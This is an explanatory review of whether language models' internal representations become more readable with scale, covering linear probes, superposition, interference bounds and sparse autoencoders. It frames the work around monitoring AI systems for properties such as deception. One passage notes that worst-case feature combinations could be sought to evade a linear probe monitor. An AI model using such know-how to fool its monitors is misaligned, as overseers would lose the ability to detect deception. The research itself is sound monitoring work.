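# Which Internal Representations Become More Structured as Language Models Scale

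## What it means for a representation to become more structured

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. To make each prediction, it converts the text into long lists of numbers, and properties of the text produce regular patterns in those lists. For example, the numbers for past-tense sentences differ in a consistent way from those for present-tense sentences. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies the internals of neural networks, call such a pattern a representation of the property. They have looked for representations of grammar, sentiment, truth, deception, harmful intent and many other properties in models of very different sizes. A model's size is its number of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

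Larger language models predict text better, but their representations are not necessarily more structured. This matters for monitoring AI systems, because some proposals depend on reading properties such as deception directly from a model's internals. Such monitoring will get easier as models grow if the representations of these properties become clearer, and harder if they blur or fragment. Published measurements conflict, partly because "structured" has several meanings and partly because it is difficult to compare a small model fairly with a large one.

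### From text to activations

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector (a list of numbers) for each token in a table. A stack of layers then updates these vectors. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described the process in terms that interpretability researchers still use. Each token has a running vector, the residual stream, and every layer reads from that vector and adds its own output back to it. A layer has two parts: attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small feed-forward network, which transforms each token's vector separately. If x is a token's vector on entering a layer, then

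x′ = x + attention(x, vectors of earlier tokens)

x″ = x′ + feedforward(x′)

and x″ goes on to the next layer. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector at the last token into a score for every possible next token.

An activation is the list of numbers that a model computes at one layer for one token. In the residual stream, the length of this list is the model's width. A ten-token sentence passing through a model with 32 layers and a width of 4,096 produces 320 activations, or about 1.3 million numbers. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so experimenters usually summarize a whole sentence by reading the activation at its last token, often the full stop.

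Larger models tend to be both wider and deeper, though width and depth do not grow at the same rate. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) show this for two families of open models.

| Model | Layers | Width |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 6 | 512 |
| Pythia 1B | 16 | 2,048 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 24 | 2,048 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5,120 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 4,096 |
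| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 8,192 |
| Llama 3 405B | 126 | 16,384 |

### Linear probes

An activation of width 4,096 is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as "is in the past tense". If the presence of a feature shifts activations along one direction in that space, that direction is called its concept direction, and a linear probe can find it. A linear probe is a linear classifier or regression that researchers train to read a property from activations without changing the model. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, fitted a probe to each layer of several image-recognition networks and compared the probes to thermometers placed at different points.

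For a property with two values, the usual choice is logistic regression. Given an activation h, the probe outputs the probability that the property is present:

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Training chooses the weights w and the offset b. The version in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) is typical. Over N examples with labels y of 0 or 1, it minimises

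−(1/N) Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] + α‖w‖²

The sum penalizes confident mistakes, and the last term keeps the weights small. Without that term, if a flat boundary could separate the classes perfectly, the loss would keep falling as w grew and never reach a minimum.

A difference-in-means probe, or mass-mean probe, needs no such optimisation. It takes the average activation μ⁺ of the examples with the property and the average μ⁻ of those without it, and uses the line between them:

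θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻, score(h) = θ·h

If the experimenter has first subtracted the overall mean from balanced data, a score above zero counts as "present".

An example in two dimensions shows how the methods differ. Suppose a concept adds (1, 0) to the activation when present and (−1, 0) when absent, and an unrelated feature, perhaps sentence length, adds either (2, 2) or (−2, −2). Four sentences cover all the combinations. The mean activation is (1, 0) with the concept and (−1, 0) without it, so the difference in means is θ = (2, 0). Logistic regression with a negligible penalty gives the direction (1, −1), and the unrelated feature does not affect projections onto it.

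| Activation | Concept | Difference-in-means score | Logistic score (w·h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 2) | present | 6 | 1 |
| (−1, −2) | present | −2 | 1 |
| (1, 2) | absent | 2 | −1 |
| (−3, −2) | absent | −6 | −1 |

Logistic regression classifies every activation correctly, while the difference-in-means probe misclassifies half of them, but logistic regression is a worse guide to the concept's direction. Adding θ to the third activation gives (3, 2), the point for the same kind of sentence with the concept present. The equivalent step along the logistic direction gives (2, 1), which adds the concept but also halves the contribution of sentence length. Marks and Tegmark (2023) described this weakness in *The Geometry of Truth* and expected it to be common, because models seem to represent more features than they have dimensions by letting directions overlap (superposition). For test data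 of the same kind as the training data, they correct the difference-in-means score to θᵀΣ⁻¹h, where Σ is the covariance of the activations around their class means. This correction tilts the decision boundary much as logistic regression does, but keeps θ as the candidate concept direction.

Papers often score probes by AUROC or balanced accuracy. AUROC is the chance that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. In the table, the difference-in-means probe ranks three of the four positive-negative pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 0.75. Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares of positives and negatives that the probe classifies correctly at a fixed threshold. At a threshold of zero, the same probe correctly classifies one of the two positives and one of the two negatives, for a balanced accuracy of 0.5.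 The scores can differ because a badly placed threshold lowers balanced accuracy but doesn't affect AUROC. Balanced accuracy is also sensitive to single errors when one class is rare. *PRISM* (2026), a study of interventions on models that call software tools, had only two unsafe actions in its validation set for one model, so missing one would have lowered balanced accuracy by 25 percentage points.

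### Five meanings of "more structured"

A representation is most often said to become more structured when a linear probe gets better at predicting a property from it on held-out examples. For instance, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that the AUROC of probes for whether an answer is correct rises from 0.80 in GPT-2 to 0.84 in GPT-2-Large.

Better transfer is a stricter requirement, because the probe has to work on data that differ from its training set in topic, form or setting. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, fitted difference-in-means probes to example sentences from linguistics papers and a textbook, then tested them on 67 datasets from another benchmark, each covering a particular kind of grammatical error. The probe beat its control on 13.4% of those datasets in a model with 14 million parameters and on 94.0% in a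 model with 14 billion.

Neither result establishes that the model uses the direction. To test that, researchers make a causal intervention, changing an activation and checking whether the output changes as predicted. A larger model is more structured in this sense if the same intervention has a stronger effect. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026), a probe told deductive, inductive and abductive problems apart with 100% balanced accuracy, but the format of the problems explained all of it, and interventions showed no functional link between the geometry and the model's reasoning. Whether an intervention's effect grows or shrinks with model size can also depend on the probe. When Marks and Tegmark pushed false statements towards "true" along directions fitted to facts about cities, the logistic direction moved the model's verdict 13% of the way in LLaMA-2-13B and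 55% in the 70B model, while the figure for the difference-in-means direction fell from 77% to 58%.

A representation can also become more compact, so that fewer dimensions are needed to separate the classes. *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) measures this as the smallest random subspace in which a flat boundary still divides the two classes of activations. Compactness and readability are only loosely related. In *The Confidence Manifold*, lower dimension was associated with higher probe scores but accounted for just 18% of their variation.

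The last meaning is agreement between models. Two models have different axes and often different widths, so their activations cannot be usefully compared number by number. *Five Architectures, One Shared Space* (2026) computes the distances between 160 passages inside each model and correlates one model's distances with another's. Across ten pairs of models, the average correlation was about 0.64 at the final layer and between 0.33 and 0.45 in the middle layers. This agreement does not make probes interchangeable. *The Confidence Manifold* found that a probe trained on GPT-2 reached an AUROC of only 0.59 on the next larger GPT-2 model, compared with 0.68 for a probe trained on that larger model, and that probes moved between model families did no better than chance.

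These properties need not rise together. As an invented example, suppose that in a small model sarcasm shifts activations by 2 units along one axis, in both film reviews and political posts, against random scatter with a standard deviation of 1. In a larger model, sarcasm shifts reviews by 4 units along one axis and political posts by 4 units along another axis at right angles to it. A probe fitted to reviews has an AUROC of 0.92 on reviews in the small model and 0.998 in the large one. On political posts, the small model's probe still scores 0.92, while the large model's falls to 0.50. Sarcasm in reviews is much easier to detect in the larger model, but the probe no longer transfers to political posts, and the concept takes up two dimensions instead of one. A researcher could therefore conclude that structure increases or decreases with scale, depending on whether they tested only on reviews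 or only for transfer.

### Width and random labels

Wider activations make any set of labels easier to separate, even meaningless ones. These measurements can therefore support a claim about model size only if this geometric effect does not explain the result.

Thomas Cover's counting theorem of 1965 states how much easier. Take p points in N dimensions, in general position, which means that no N or fewer of them are linearly dependent. Of the 2ᵖ ways to sort the points into two classes, let C(p, N) be the number that a flat boundary through the origin can separate. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives it by adding one point at a time. Every separable sorting of the existing points extends to at least one sorting that includes the new point, because the boundary already leaves that point on one side. If some separating boundary can pass exactly through the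 new point, a tiny tilt puts the point on either side, and the sorting extends to two. Forcing the boundary through a given point uses up one degree of freedom, so there are C(p, N − 1) sortings with two extensions. Hence

C(p + 1, N) = C(p, N) + C(p, N − 1)

and, by repeated substitution,

C(p, N) = 2 × [the sum of "p − 1 choose i" for i from 0 to N − 1]

Of the 8 ways to sort three points in a plane, 2 × (1 + 2) = 6 are separable. Dividing C(p, N) by 2ᵖ gives the probability that random labels are separable, which equals the probability of getting at most N − 1 heads in p − 1 tosses of a fair coin.

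For 10,000 points, the expected number of heads is just under 5,000, with a standard deviation of 50. Llama 3 8B has a width of 4,096, about 18 standard deviations below the expected number, so a probe of that width will practically never separate 10,000 randomly labelled points. Llama 3 70B has a width of 8,192, about 64 standard deviations above it, so a probe of that width practically always will. A researcher who labelled 10,000 activations at random and measured accuracy only on the training data would therefore find what looked like a perfect linear representation of the labels in the larger model.

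Real activations often lie close to surfaces of lower dimension, unlike random points, so the crossover at a width of 5,000 is only a guide. Wherever the crossover falls, researchers have to test probes on held-out data, where a probe trained on coin-toss labels scores 50% at every width. They can also equalise the width. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) multiplies activations by a random matrix that compresses them to 64 numbers, and the same compression would give probes on small and large models the same number of inputs.

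### Control labels

Testing a probe on held-out data protects against noise but not against shortcuts that also work on the test set. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced a check for one such shortcut. They were probing ELMo, a language model that predates today's large transformers, for parts of speech, and a probe could succeed by recognising each word and remembering its usual part of speech. So they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, the same wherever the word appeared, and trained a second probe on these control labels. Because the random tags are unrelated to grammar, whatever the second probe achieves comes from memorising words.

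The linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on control tags. Hewitt and Liang call the difference, 26.0 points, the probe's selectivity. A more flexible probe with a hidden layer scored about the same on the real tags (97.3%) but reached 92.8% on the random control tags, for a selectivity of 4.5, which is a good reason to keep probes linear. Selectivity also reversed a comparison between representations. ELMo's first layer had higher accuracy than its second (97.2% to 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 to 31.4). A comparison between two model sizes could reverse in the same way if word identity is easier to read from one of them.

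*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control labels on the grounds that fixed random tags create a task that is unlike natural language and that a pure memoriser does best. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on control labels dropped substantially when the underlying model had random weights, so the control score depends on the representation as well as on the probe. This makes control scores harder to compare across model sizes, because the representation changes with size. Low selectivity is a reason for caution, but a small difference in selectivity between two models is weak evidence about either.

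Later studies design their controls to test for specific shortcuts that a probe might use. Li and Kim trained control probes on sentences with shuffled labels and required the real probes to beat them by a margin that was statistically significant and at least 5 percentage points. Because a probe might merely detect an activation's position in the text, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shuffled labels only among activations at the same position. The real probes still scored higher, by an average of 0.284 in AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B.

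Random directions are another popular control, but their results are easy to misread. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that random directions in six models had an AUROC near 0.5 at every layer. Their average AUROC has to be near 0.5, because a random direction is as likely to point one way as the opposite way. The spread around that average is the informative figure, and it was narrow in that study.

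Some shortcuts that a probe can use come from its dataset. *Character Information in Language Models* (Acharya, Rimal and colleagues, 2026) probed 16 models for facts about spelling, including how often a given letter occurs in a word. The first version of the counting task selected examples so that high counts came mostly from long words. Word length alone predicted the answer 43.9% of the time, compared with 31.1% for always guessing the most common answer. The probe beat a baseline based only on such surface facts about the word in just 2 of the 16 models. After a redesign removed the shortcuts, it beat the baseline in 14.

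### Layers, families and the meaning of size

Researchers usually fit a probe at every layer and report the best one, so a deeper model has more chances to score well by luck. If every layer had the same true accuracy and each measurement carried independent noise of 2 percentage points, the best of 32 layers would overstate that accuracy by about 4.1 points on average, and the best of 80 by about 4.9. Errors at neighbouring layers are correlated, so the real bias is smaller, but it can still determine a result. In models of brain recordings, *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) found that using the test data to choose the layer raised the peak score by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 in the worst case.

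The solution is to choose the layer on separate data. Acharya and colleagues did so, and gave every model the same 12 evenly spaced candidates. The remaining advantage of picking the peak was between 0.001 and 0.019 and did not grow with depth. But validation data can also lead to a poor choice of layer. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), the standard selection procedure picked unusually early layers for two of the probes on Llama 3.3 70B, and those probes were weak or close to chance on most tests. Fixing the layer in advance avoids this problem but introduces a different bias. Li and Kim always read the last layer, which may understate what large models represent. In *The Confidence Manifold*, the last layer was the best one for GPT-2 models, while larger models peaked between 46% and 75% of the way through.

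The effect of scale is harder to isolate when comparing models across families. *The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment* (2025) plots the test accuracy of emotion probes against width and finds a clear jump at around 2,000 dimensions. The accuracy is measured on held-out data, so the probes' ability to fit random labels does not explain the jump. But the models come from different families, and differences in their training data or design could produce it as well as width. Comparing models within a commercial family does not fully solve this problem. According to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), Google trained the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 on 2 trillion tokens and the 27-billion-parameter one on 14 trillion. A difference between the two could therefore come from the larger model having 27 times the parameters or 7 times the data. It could also come from measured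 capability, since the larger model is better at most tasks, and a probe for the truth of a statement is unlikely to succeed in a model that never learned the fact.

Biderman and colleagues built the Pythia models to separate some of these factors. They trained eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on the same 300 billion tokens in the same order. Some pairs help separate the effects of depth and width. The 1B and 1.4B models have the same width but different depths, while the 2.8B and 6.9B models both have 32 layers but different widths. Each model also has 154 saved checkpoints, so a researcher can compare a small model late in training with a large one early in training, at similar capability. Because every model saw the same number of tokens, the amount of data relative to size still varies, from over 4,000 tokens per parameter for the smallest model to about 25 for the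 largest. Even the largest Pythia model is far smaller than the models that people most want to monitor.

Where no such series of models is available, researchers can compare each model with others in its family and pool the slopes across families. Acharya and colleagues did this with seven families. When a prompt asked about a word's spelling, the extra signal at the answer position grew with model size, at the same rate within families as across them. Spelling information at the word's own tokens showed no reliable growth in the same models. They also found a trend that was an artefact of the measurement scale. The gap between a probe's accuracy on a word's last letter and the model's own accuracy shrank from 0.424 in the smallest models to 0.013 in the largest, but by then the probe was at 99% to 100% and could hardly improve. On a logit scale, which does not compress differences near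 the ceiling, the correlation between the gap and model size weakened from −0.81 to −0.31 and was no longer significant.

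## How many concepts fit in a model and how much they interfere

An activation space of width 4,096 has at most 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions. A model that gave every feature its own perpendicular direction would run out long before covering the people, places, word senses and styles that appear in ordinary text. The leading explanation of how models represent more features than this is superposition, the use of slightly overlapping directions. The overlap causes interference, because an active feature also shifts activations a little along the directions of other features, which makes those features harder to read.

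A wider model could use its extra dimensions to reduce interference, to represent more features, or some of each. Reducing interference would make a given feature easier to find, while representing more features would leave more to search through. Below, d is the width, n is the number of features, and k is the number of features active at once.

### A toy model of superposition

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated the effect in networks small enough to inspect completely. Each input x is a list of n numbers, one per feature. A feature is usually zero and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1, and the share of zeros is its sparsity. The network squeezes the input into d numbers and then tries to rebuild it:

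h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Column i of W, written wᵢ, is the direction of feature i. The column's length is close to 1 if the network represents the feature and close to 0 if it doesn't. Training minimises the squared difference between x and x′, with more weight on the more important features.

A network with only two dimensions for five features represents more of the features as they become sparser. When every feature is always present, the network gives the two most important features a dimension each and drops the other three. At 80% sparsity, it represents four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represents all five, arranged as a pentagon.

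The simplest case, two features on one axis, shows why. Suppose feature A points in the positive direction and feature B in the negative. If only A is present, at strength 0.7, then h = 0.7. The output for A is 0.7, and the output for B is ReLU(−0.7) = 0, so both are correct. Errors arise only when A and B are present together and partly cancel. If each is independently present in 5% of inputs, that happens in 0.25% of them. Dropping B would cause errors in the 5% of inputs that contain it, 20 times as many. If both features were always present, they would cancel every time, and it would be better to drop one. The ReLU is essential here, because a purely linear network never benefits from representing more features than it has dimensions.

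Elhage and colleagues describe the outcome as a competition between the benefit of representing a feature and the interference it causes. They also trained networks with 400 equally important features and about 30 dimensions, and found that doubling the dimensions doubled the number of features the network learned but did not separate them any better. They warn that it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

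### Interference between random directions

A short calculation shows how much interference to expect if feature directions are random. Take two random vectors of length 1 in d dimensions, and rotate the axes so that the first vector lies along the first axis. The overlap of the two vectors, meaning their dot product, is then just the first coordinate of the second vector. The squares of that vector's d coordinates add up to 1, and no coordinate is special, so each square averages 1/d. The typical overlap is therefore

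1/√d

or 0.031 at a width of 1,024 and 0.011 at a width of 8,192.

Now suppose that k features are active, each with strength 1, so that the activation h is the sum of their directions. To check for some other feature i, a probe computes wᵢ·h. The right answer is 0, but the probe picks up k small overlaps, some positive and some negative. Their variances add to k × 1/d, so the typical interference is

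√(k/d)

For k = 50, this is 0.22 at a width of 1,024 and 0.08 at a width of 8,192, against a signal of 1 when the feature is present. (The value of 50 is a convention, not a measurement. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a set of feature dictionaries for seven Qwen models, allows 50 or 100 active features per token.)

That difference matters most when searching for many features at once. Suppose 50 of a model's 100,000 features are present, and a researcher counts a feature as present when its score exceeds 0.5. At a width of 1,024, that threshold is 2.3 standard deviations above zero, and about 1,200 absent features would exceed it by chance, far more than the 50 that are present. At a width of 8,192, the threshold is 6.4 standard deviations above zero, and practically no absent features would exceed it.

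Training can do little to reduce the average overlap among features below that of random directions. A 1974 theorem by Lloyd Welch implies that the mean squared overlap among n directions in d dimensions is at least (n − d)/(d(n − 1)). For 100,000 features and a width of 1,024, this minimum is only 1% below 1/d, the value for random directions. Training can, however, give some features less overlap than others.

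The benefit of width also disappears if the number of active features grows in proportion to it. With 400 active features instead of 50, interference at a width of 8,192 is back to 0.22. A larger model may well have more active features per token, so we can't tell from the formula alone whether its features are easier to read.

### Why loss falls as models get wider

In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) used a version of the toy model to explain why larger language models have lower loss, the error that training minimises. They gave 10,240 features different frequencies and varied the model's width from 8 to 1,024. They also controlled the amount of superposition through weight decay, a training setting. Positive weight decay shrinks most feature vectors to near zero, while negative weight decay pushes every vector towards a length of 1.

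Under weak superposition, a network of width d represents roughly the d most frequent features with little overlap and ignores the rest. Its loss is proportional to the total frequency of the ignored features, so it depends on the data. If the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to 1/i^α, with α above 1, the loss falls as 1/d^(α−1). With α = 1.2, doubling the width would lower the loss by only 13%.

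Under strong superposition, the network represents all n features and its loss comes from their overlaps. The error in reading a feature is proportional to a typical overlap, which is 1/√d for a network of width d. The loss squares that error, so it falls as 1/d. This held for three very different frequency distributions, with fitted exponents of 1.01, 1.0 and 0.89. But when frequency fell off very steeply (α above about 1.5), crowded rare features dominated the loss and the exponent depended on α again.

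Liu and colleagues then examined four families of open models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, ranging from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and took its direction from the final matrix, which converts activations into token scores. The vocabularies are many times larger than the models' widths, yet every token had a vector of substantial length, so by this measure the models are in strong superposition. The mean squared overlap between token vectors roughly followed 1/d, where d is the width, though the data were too noisy for a fit. They fitted the loss as a term proportional to 1/d^a plus a constant for each combination of model family and test dataset, and obtained a = 0.91 ± 0.04. Published results for Chinchilla, another series of models, imply a = 0.88 ± 0.06.

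The agreement is good, but token vectors at the output differ from concepts in the middle layers, where most probes for truth or deception operate. Wider models in these families are usually deeper too, so the fit doesn't show that width alone lowers the loss. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that some loss comes from processing in the layers, and argue that this part probably shrinks at a similar rate when designers balance depth and width. The results make it plausible that interference falls with width in real models, but they don't measure interference for any particular concept.

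A follow-up, *Emergent phases of superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026), removed the external control and let training determine how many features the network represented. With 10,000 equally common features and an average of 50 active at a time, narrow networks represented only some of them. The vectors of the others shrank to nearly zero, even though all the features were equally useful. Wider networks represented more features, until at a critical width they represented all of them. Beyond that point, extra width only reduced interference.

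The critical width comes from comparing two costs. Ignoring a feature costs a fixed amount, whatever the width. Representing it costs interference, which grows with the number of active features and shrinks with width. The two balance at a width proportional to

k log(n/k)

The critical width depends only weakly on the total number of features, n. With k = 50, raising n from 10,000 to a million less than doubles the width, while doubling k nearly doubles it.

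The network represents rarer features last. Guo and colleagues also found that common features take up more dimensions and have less interference. If language models behave in the same way, a rare concept might be missing from a small model, appear with heavy interference in a medium-sized one and become clear only in a large one. Guo and colleagues have not tested this in language models. It would matter for safety research because the behaviours researchers most want to detect may well be rare in training text.

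### Reading every feature in every context

The √(k/d) formula describes typical interference, but a monitor that must never be wrong needs a stronger guarantee. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) derives how much width that guarantee requires. The paper distinguishes linear representation from linear access, which researchers often treat as the same idea. Under linear representation, an activation is a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by its feature's value. Under linear access, a linear probe can recover each of those values from the activation.

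Let z be the list of n feature values, each between −1 and 1, with at most k of them nonzero. Let A be the matrix whose columns are the feature directions aᵢ, so that the activation is Az, and let bᵢ be the probe for feature i. Linear access to within an error ε means that

|bᵢ·Az − zᵢ| < ε

for every feature and every permitted z. For a fixed ε, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng prove that a width of order k² log n is enough and that a width of order (k²/log k) × log(n/k) is necessary. Because n appears only inside a logarithm, the number of features a model can store and read linearly can grow exponentially with its width. The number active at once is far more restricted.

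The k² comes from the worst case. In typical inputs, positive and negative overlaps largely cancel, leaving interference of about √(k/d). But a guarantee must also cover inputs where all k active features shift a probe's output in the same direction. Their overlaps, each about 1/√d, then add up to k/√d, and keeping that sum below ε requires a width of at least k²/ε². The logarithm appears because, among many features, the largest overlaps are well above the typical one. Ignoring that factor, the two cases for k = 50 compare as follows.

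| Width | Typical interference, √(k/d) | All overlaps in the same direction, k/√d |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.22 | 1.56 |
| 4,096 | 0.11 | 0.78 |
| 8,192 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| 16,384 | 0.06 | 0.39 |

A width of 5,000 is typically enough to keep interference below 0.1, but guaranteeing this takes a width of 250,000. Real text falls between these two cases. Related features tend to occur together, so their interference does not always cancel, but an ordinary document is unlikely to contain the worst combination of features for a given probe. Someone trying to evade a monitor might look for that combination.

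The proof that no arrangement can avoid the k² starts from the matrix of all products bᵢ·aⱼ. Its diagonal entries must be close to 1, but its rank is at most d. A theorem by Noga Alon shows that if d is too small, such a matrix must have a sizeable off-diagonal entry, which means that one feature disturbs another's probe. This holds for every large subset of the features, so there must be many such pairs. It follows by counting that at least 2k other features disturb the same probe. At least k of them shift its output in the same direction, and an input that activates those k breaks the guarantee. Adding a threshold or a ReLU to the probe does not avoid the k².

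Classical results in compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, show that a nonlinear decoder can recover all the features at a width of order k log(n/k). This is the same order as the critical width in the toy model. Over some range of widths, a model may therefore represent a feature that no linear probe can read reliably in every context. In that range, a failed probe would not show that the feature is absent.

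The framework also allows a feature's direction and its best probe to differ. In an example from Garg and colleagues, "happy" has the direction (1, 0) and "cat" has the direction (1/2, √3/2), an angle of 60 degrees. The probes (1, −1/√3) and (0, 2/√3) recover both features without error, because each probe is at right angles to the other feature's direction. Interference depends on the overlap between one feature's direction and another feature's probe, so two concepts do not necessarily become harder to tell apart when their directions move closer together in a larger model.

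### Searching for features with sparse autoencoders

For a researcher who has labelled examples of one concept, lower interference in a wider model is simply an advantage. A researcher who wants a full inventory of what a model represents, including features that nobody thought to label, faces a longer list. The main tool for that task is the sparse autoencoder, which rewrites each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary:

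h ≈ c + f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + f_M v_M

Here v₁ to v_M are the dictionary's directions, c is a constant vector, and all but a few of the strengths f₁ to f_M are zero for any given activation. One common design keeps only the k largest strengths. Training minimises the squared error of the reconstruction. Researchers then interpret a direction by reading the texts in which it is active, and some use these directions to detect or steer safety-relevant behaviour.

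In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI tested the method on models of increasing size that share GPT-4's architecture. With 32 active entries per token, larger models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error, and their error fell more slowly as the dictionary grew. This is the most direct evidence that large models are harder to decompose, but it does not show why. Larger models might have more features, more features active per token, or more structure that no sparse sum captures.

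Their largest dictionary, for GPT-4, had 16 million entries. When they replaced the activations at one layer with the dictionary's reconstructions, GPT-4's loss rose to that of a model trained with 10% of the compute. The same dictionary scored 98.2% on a more lenient measure, the share of loss recovered compared with setting the activations to zero.

Larger dictionaries reduced the error, but with diminishing returns. With 50 active entries per token, the formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to GPT-4 implies that the reducible part of the error falls as M^(−0.181), where M is the dictionary size, so halving that part takes a dictionary about 46 times as large. The irreducible part at this setting is about 19% of the variance in the activations. If the fit holds beyond the sizes they tested, no dictionary would get below that level without using more entries per token.

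Large dictionaries can also miss features. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained a dictionary of 34 million entries on Claude 3 Sonnet, but only 12 million of the entries were active in a long sample of text. Whether a dictionary had an entry for a particular city, animal, food or chemical element depended predictably on how often that concept appeared in the data. Gao and colleagues changed the training and reduced the share of inactive entries to 7% in their largest dictionary, but a dictionary with few inactive entries can still lack rare concepts that the model represents.

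Some extra entries divide an existing entry into narrower ones instead of capturing missing concepts, which is called feature splitting. For example, an entry for legal language might become separate entries for contracts, statutes and court rulings. Splitting can be useful, but it means the number of entries is not a count of the model's features. A related problem is absorption, in which a narrow entry takes over some cases from a broad one. An entry for "city" might not activate on Paris because an entry for Paris activates instead, and a monitor relying on the "city" entry would miss those cases.

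He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, compared dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 entries on Qwen3-1.7B, with the same target number of active entries. On attention outputs, the larger dictionary preserved the model's performance less consistently across layers. They suggested splitting and absorption as the cause but did not test this.

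### Errors that larger dictionaries leave behind

*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) examined whether a large enough dictionary would remove all of a sparse autoencoder's error, as it would if missing features were the only cause. The paper studied Gemma 2 2B and 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and split the error into the part that a linear function of the original activation can predict and the part that it cannot. In the middle layers of the Gemma models, with the number of active entries fixed, the linear part shrank as dictionaries grew, but the nonlinear part stayed roughly constant. A new sparse autoencoder trained on the nonlinear part had higher error and less interpretable entries than one trained on the linear part, so the nonlinear part probably contains fewer undiscovered features. Tokens that small dictionaries reconstructed badly were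 mostly the ones that large dictionaries reconstructed badly.

One explanation is that some features are curves rather than straight directions. The day of the week, for example, might trace a curve through activation space, which a sum of a few straight directions can only approximate. *The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea with 844 published dictionaries covering every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. In both models, error fell more slowly with dictionary size at layers where the activations lay on more strongly curved surfaces. Curvature predicted how quickly error fell better than layer depth did, even for blocks of layers left out of the fit.

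Curvature and the number of dimensions a surface occupies tend to rise together in real models, so Zaher and colleagues also built 150 artificial surfaces on which the two varied independently. More dimensions mainly slowed the improvement from larger dictionaries, while more curvature mainly raised the error that remained at the largest size. Sparse autoencoders reconstructed flat surfaces almost perfectly. The evidence for a permanent limit is still weak, because in the language models they could estimate the remaining error at only six layers, and the published dictionaries differ in training budget as well as size.

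The usual score for a dictionary, the share of variance it explains, can hide large errors. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) studied ten models from 70 million to 70 billion parameters. In the middle layers, a few extremely large values put between 70% and 99.9% of the variance along a single direction. A dictionary that reproduces that direction gets an excellent score almost regardless of how well it reproduces everything else. On Qwen-2.5-7B, the paper's dictionaries explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained. Comparing explained variance between a small and a large model could therefore reflect the strength of one direction and reveal little about the models' concepts.

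The same direction affects which entries look important. Delisle and Tan trained several dictionaries on the same activations from different random starting points, and ranked entries by how much the model's loss rose when they removed each one. In five of the models, 43 to 48 of the top 50 entries had no close match in another run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 entries chosen at random. Each run had split the dominant direction differently. When they removed that direction before training, 73% to 99.5% of the top entries in the affected models had a match. Across whole dictionaries, though, still only 44% to 68% of entries had one, so a good part of any dictionary depends on the random starting point.

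Model size had no consistent effect on this problem. The share of top entries that matched without the correction fell from 56% in Llama 3.1 8B to 38% in the 70B model, but rose from 87% in Gemma 2 2B to 92% in the 9B model.

The number of features in a model is also hard to measure. *ScopeSAE* (2026) applied one method to four Llama and Qwen models between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters and concluded that the larger ones contain more separable factors. But it also raised the number of active entries in proportion to width, which alone could produce some of that increase. Holding that number fixed would not make the comparison neutral either, because a larger model may really have more features active at once.

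### Models trained to keep concepts apart

All of these dictionaries describe models after ordinary training, which does nothing to make features easy to find. Guide Labs, a company that sells models with interpretability built in, takes the opposite approach. Its researchers label the training text with more than 33,000 concepts and insert a concept module just before the matrix that produces token scores. The module splits the activation into three parts:

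h = known concepts + discovered concepts + remainder

Because the final matrix is linear, each token's score is also an exact sum of three contributions. The model is trained to predict text, detect the labelled concepts, reconstruct the activation, and keep the known and discovered parts from carrying the same information.

Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) reports how well this works in models trained with amounts of compute spanning three orders of magnitude. The team measured the accuracy of concept detection, the separation of known from discovered concepts, the share of each prediction that passes through concepts, and the match between learned concepts and their human labels. To separate the effects of the number of parameters P and the number of training tokens D, they fitted each measure m with

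m(P, D) = e ± (A·P^(−α) + B·D^(−β))

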